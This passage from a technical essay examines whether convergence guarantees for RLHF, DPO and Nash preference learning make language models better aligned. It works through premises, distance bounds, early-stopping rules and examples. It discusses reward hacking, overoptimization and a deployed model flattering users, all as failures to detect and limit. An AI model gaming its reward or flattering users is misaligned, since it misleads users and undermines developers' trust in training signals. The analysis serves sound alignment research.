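As with rewards, a few errors may be much larger. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, warn that preference models, like reward models, are unreliable on answers unlike those in their data, and that training exploits this. They propose pessimistic objectives for both. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proves a guarantee for a pessimistic version of the equilibrium.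 The bound on its shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but grows with the square root of a measure of how poorly the data cover the equilibrium policy. The game still needs relevant data, although it drops the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium can be more sensitive to a single error than RLHF is. If the preference model predicts that a bad answer beats each alternative 51% of the time, that answer becomes the Condorcet winner and receives all the probability, however rare it was in the reference policy.

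At the same τ, the regularized equilibrium can look safer than RLHF because τ again has different units in the two methods. In the worked case with the one-in-a-thousand answer, a score gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 73%. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives the bad answer only 1% of the time, compared with 96% for RLHF. At τ = 0.023, the equilibrium also gives the bad answer 96% of the time.

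Nash methods have one advantage, which they share with IPO. Win rates are bounded, so training with a KL penalty can multiply the odds between two answers by at most exp(1/τ). This rules out the catastrophic failure that heavy-tailed rewards allow, though any bounded reward would also rule it out.

Bounded payoffs don't help when the raters are wrong. In the five-rater example, suppose A is correct and B is a confident falsehood that three of the five raters believe. A perfect preference model would reproduce the raters' votes exactly, and the preference matrix would be the same if B were correct and A false. The unregularized equilibrium would always give the falsehood. RLHF without a KL penalty would choose A or B depending on how often C was sampled, regardless of which is true.

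## Does faster or guaranteed convergence make a model better aligned?

A convergence theorem shows that training approaches a particular policy. Concluding that the trained model will be aligned takes a longer argument:

1. Training reaches the target that the theorem names.
2. The target summarizes the comparisons correctly.
3. The comparisons express what the raters want.
4. What the raters want is what the model should do.
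5. Every step towards the target is an improvement.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, a model trained to convergence is aligned. Premise 5 matters because developers usually stop training before convergence, and a faster algorithm then helps only if getting closer to convergence makes the model better aligned.

### Which premises the theorems support

Convergence theorems support premise 1, but real training rarely meets their assumptions in full. Voting theory is relevant to premise 2. For instance, it shows that the unregularized Nash equilibrium always picks the Condorcet winner, but it doesn't show that the majority should prevail. Distortion bounds are relevant to premise 3 because they limit the average utility lost when comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. No theorem about preference data can establish premise 4, since the data don't show whether raters were right to want what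 they chose. Premise 5 holds only in special cases.

Some researchers still conclude that convergence makes a model better aligned. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, write that in Nash learning "alignment reduces to finding the Nash equilibrium". Cai and colleagues, in their survey of game-theoretic methods, call a small duality gap "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". They define alignment as not losing to any rival policy under the raters' preferences. Premise 1 is enough under that definition, but a model that repeats a popular falsehood could also meet the definition.

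Kim and colleagues make a narrower claim. They consider closeness to the target policy a more natural notion of alignment than high average reward, but they assume premises 2 and 3 in their theorem on on-policy DPO.

Gölz and colleagues argue that convergence does not imply better alignment, because even with unlimited comparisons a method can end up far from the policy with the highest average utility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also cautions that a high preference score "is evidence, not a guarantee."

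### Distance to the target and distance to a good policy

We can measure the disagreement with *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers. It runs from 0 to 1 and obeys the triangle inequality:

distance(trained, good) ≤ distance(trained, target) + distance(target, good).

A faster algorithm shrinks only the first term on the right. KL divergence doesn't satisfy this inequality, but total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a proven KL divergence of 0.01 means the model is within about 0.07 of the target in total variation.

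Suppose that on the same budget a slow algorithm ends 0.10 from the target and a fast one ends 0.01 from it. If the target is 0.02 from a good policy, using the fast algorithm lowers the bound by 75%, from 0.12 to 0.03. If the target is 0.60 away, it lowers the bound by only about 13%, from 0.70 to 0.61.

Getting closer to the target can also make the model worse. The next table uses the five raters' Bradley-Terry scores, a uniform reference policy and RLHF with τ = 0.1. The middle rows are the optima for larger values of τ, which some algorithms pass through on the way to the target. The last two columns are for cases where only one answer is correct.

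| Policy | Distance to target | Distance to good policy if A is correct | Distance to good policy if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Optimum for τ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Optimum for τ = 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Target, τ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If A is correct, convergence removes nearly all the error. If B is correct, the model improves slightly while it drops C, then gets worse as A replaces B. The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound on the error. If a model is within 0.13 of a target that is 0.95 from the good policy, it must be at least 0.82 from the good policy, so the convergence theorem guarantees a bad model in that case.

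*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides a model's shortfall on its training objective into optimization error (training stopped short), estimation error (the data were finite) and approximation error (the network can't represent the best policy). Faster updates reduce only the optimization error. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton), training a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not improve the true quality of the resulting answers, but one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

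A model at a total distance of only 0.001 from a perfectly safe policy could still give a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 requests.

### What a known target is good for

Convergence guarantees have uses that don't depend on the target being good. For example, a developer can examine the target before paying for training, because reward scores and reference probabilities are enough to calculate its odds between any two candidate answers. For the five raters, this calculation shows that a model trained with RLHF will nearly always answer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests using the axioms of voting theory as an "audit vocabulary" for learned systems. An auditor might check whether a target picks the Condorcet winner, or whether adding copies of a bad answer changes the result.

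Knowing what an algorithm should converge to also helps developers trace failures. At the KL-regularized optimum, r(y) − τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Suppose a trained model flatters its users. If this quantity is about equal for flattering and frank answers, optimization has worked, and the developer should look for the fault in the reward or the labels. If it is much higher for frank answers, the model gives them less often than the optimal policy would, and better optimization would help.

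Guaranteed convergence of the current policy also prevents training from cycling endlessly. A model that cycles through three answers may pass a safety test in one round and fail it in the next. Once training settles, testing one late version helps predict how later versions will behave.

Finally, a faster algorithm can save labels. In the earlier calculation, on-policy DPO needed about 40,000 comparisons to reach the accuracy that offline learning reached with a million. Spending the savings on more of the same comparisons would achieve little, since going from 40,000 to a million raises the highest achievable gain in Aouad and colleagues' model by only about 14%. At $1 per comparison, the 960,000 saved would instead pay for 9,600 expert checks at $100 each. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' clinical experiment, eight well-chosen notes were enough to correct the AI judge. This seems the strongest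 argument that speed can improve alignment, though the improvement comes from what the developer buys with the savings.

### Stopping before the target

If the reward is wrong, stopping early can limit the damage. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed a stopping rule with a proof. They treat each reward function as a vector, after removing any part that doesn't affect how it ranks policies, and assume that the true reward lies within a known angle θ of the learned one.

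If the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most θ, a training step must improve the true reward when its direction is less than 90° − θ from the learned reward. Training should therefore stop once the learned reward's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its largest possible rate, which is half that rate for θ = 30°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids with random rewards. Without the rule, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

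The rule also fails if θ is too small, and θ is hard to estimate. In the earlier example with ordinary, good and bad answers, the reward model scored 99.9% of the reference policy's answers correctly. The angle between the learned and true rewards is still 120°, because the calculation counts every possible answer equally, however rare.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers need a principled limit on optimization because nobody can know in advance where the training objective will stop matching the true goal. But the same ignorance makes it hard to set that limit. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the divergence from the reference grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the allowed divergence. Their model accounts for errors from having too few labels, but not for biases that all the raters share.

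Stopping early does not prevent harm if training favors unacceptable answers from the first step. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability and s is a spurious feature such as a confident tone. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers 50% of the time each, one acceptable but plain (q = 1, s = 0) and the other unacceptable but confident (q = 0, s = 1). If α = 0.4, the acceptable answer's share falls from the start and reaches 12% at τ = 0.1. If α = 0.6, its share rises to 88% at the same τ, so stopping early only reduces quality.

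The true reward may also change direction more than once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theorem under which stronger optimization either always moves the true reward in the same direction or reverses its direction exactly once. This can't hold for every combination of learned and true rewards. Suppose four answers have learned scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 but true rewards of 0, 1, −1 and 2, and each is rarer than the last by a rapidly growing factor. As τ falls, the policy favours each answer in turn, so the true reward rises, falls and rises again, and a developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the best answer.

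Measuring quality during training avoids some of this guesswork. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run when scores on outside tests show overoptimization. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimizing, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping at a fixed point in training, or when the loss levelled off, either raised far too many false alarms or caught only about half as many bad runs. In an experiment on Llama 2 7B, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that stopping when signs of reward hacking were detected worked better than adding a KL penalty. Such methods still depend on measuring the right thing, and OpenAI's release tests missed ChatGPT's flattery because none of them measured it.

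### The same path sooner, or a different path?

Whether a faster algorithm removes the protection of early stopping depends on the path it takes. Suppose each update maximizes the average reward minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t), where η is the step size. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) gives the solution, which for a fixed reward r is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ητ/(1+ητ)) π_t(y)^(1/(1+ητ)) exp[η r(y)/(1+ητ)].

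If training starts from the reference policy, every later policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp[s_t r(y)], where

s_t = (1/τ)[1 − (1 + ητ)^(−t)].

This is the RLHF target for a KL coefficient of 1/s_t. Stopping early therefore gives the same policy as training to convergence with a larger τ, and η changes only the speed. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that two standard reinforcement learning methods also take multiplicative steps when every answer has its own adjustable score.

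In the example with ordinary, good and bad answers, the true reward peaks at 0.49 when the coefficient is about 0.35. If the final coefficient is 0.1, training reaches the peak after about 34 updates with η = 0.1 and between the third and fourth updates with η = 1. With η = 10, the first update takes the coefficient to 0.2, where the true reward is −0.19, below its starting value of 0.10. Training with η = 10 follows the same path but skips the peak, so a developer using it needs smaller steps near the peak.

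Other algorithms take a different path to the same target. Ordinary gradient ascent changes each answer's score in proportion to how often the model gives that answer. If we treat each type in the example as a single answer, the bad answer's probability barely changes at first because it starts at 0.1%. The good answer becomes dominant, and the true reward rises above 0.99, twice as high as it ever gets on the other path, before the bad answer eventually replaces the good one. Gradient ascent's slowness would have been a drawback if the rare answer had been the excellent one.

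Experiments on language models show both patterns. In Gao and colleagues' study, adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. But reinforcement learning took a different course from picking the best of n samples. It initially needed a larger rise in the learned reward to reach the same true quality, but later peaked at a higher true quality.

The path also explains why Ackermann and colleagues got better summaries by periodically resetting the reference. Between resets, the reward levelled off first, and the reward model became more accurate on the current model's answers only with further training. A developer who stopped at the plateau would have missed that benefit. Resets made almost no difference to DPO, with which the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 45.5% with resets and 45.9% without.

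They also found that training can improve results on some prompts while worsening them on others, even when a program checks the answers. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of training on mathematics problems without a penalty, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With their gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) controls the training path more directly by projecting each update back onto a learning trajectory that the developer trusts.

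### When a certificate misleads

A developer might treat a convergence guarantee as evidence of good behaviour and test the model less. Wang, Liu and Blanchet warn that the training signal can improve while true quality declines.

Calculating the duality gap also requires the strongest possible opponent. For a language model, a developer can only search for strong opponents, and a weak search underestimates the gap. A measured gap near zero may therefore mean only that the developer hasn't found an opponent that wins. An and Du describe the same problem in auctions designed by neural networks, where designers check how much a bidder could gain by lying. A weak search can miss profitable lies and make it look as if bidders have nothing to gain by lying.

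### Matching remedies to premises

| Premise | Possible remedies | Problem that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training reaches the target | Fresh comparisons from the current model; updates with proven convergence | A bad target |
| 2. The target summarizes the comparisons correctly | A different target, such as the Nash equilibrium or proportional shares | Mistaken or biased labels |
| 3. The comparisons express what raters want | Repeated questions to the same rater; ratings of strength; more time to check answers | Harmful or ill-informed wishes |
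| 4. What raters want is what the model should do | Expert review; standards for the model's role | Disagreement about the standards |
| 5. Every step is an improvement | Outside tests during training; penalties that change the path | Faults that the tests don't measure |

The OpenAI update, for example, added a signal that favoured agreeable answers. A faster optimizer would have made the model flatter users sooner, and switching to Nash learning wouldn't have helped if most users preferred flattering answers.

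### Should preferences be the standard at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) directly challenges premise 4. The paper calls approaches "preferentist" if they assume that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, and that AI systems should be aligned with someone's preferences.

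One of their objections is that rational people need not follow expected utility theory, which requires a person to be able to rank every pair of options. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may find neither better, without finding them equally good. If the two were equally good, a small pay rise in law would make law the better choice, but this person may remain torn. Comparison data have no label for this kind of indecision. Suppose a rater who is torn between two answers picks each half the time, and picks a slightly improved version of the first over the original 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that the rater will also pick the improved version over the second answer 90% of the time, although the rater may still pick each half the time.

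Another objection is that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A user who wants help stalking a former partner can have preferences as consistent as those of a user who wants help with a garden.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant. For example, a student may prefer a finished essay, while the standards for a tutor require an explanation. They argue that people with different values could benefit from shared standards that limit harm.

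A defender of preferences could reply that we should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. This would exclude many mistakes, but Maier and colleagues note that such idealized preferences are no easier to specify. The defender could also object that role standards let whoever writes them overrule everyone else. That is a serious concern for personal matters such as taste, where the person's own preference is usually the best guide. The objection is much weaker when an answer could harm someone outside the conversation, because the user's and raters' preferences may not reflect that person's interests.

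A developer can adopt role standards and keep the same algorithms by asking raters which answer better meets the standard, rather than which they like more. The convergence theorems then apply to the new preference matrix, but premises 2 and 3 still need defending. For example, if B is false but three of the five raters believe it, a majority will still choose B as the more accurate answer.
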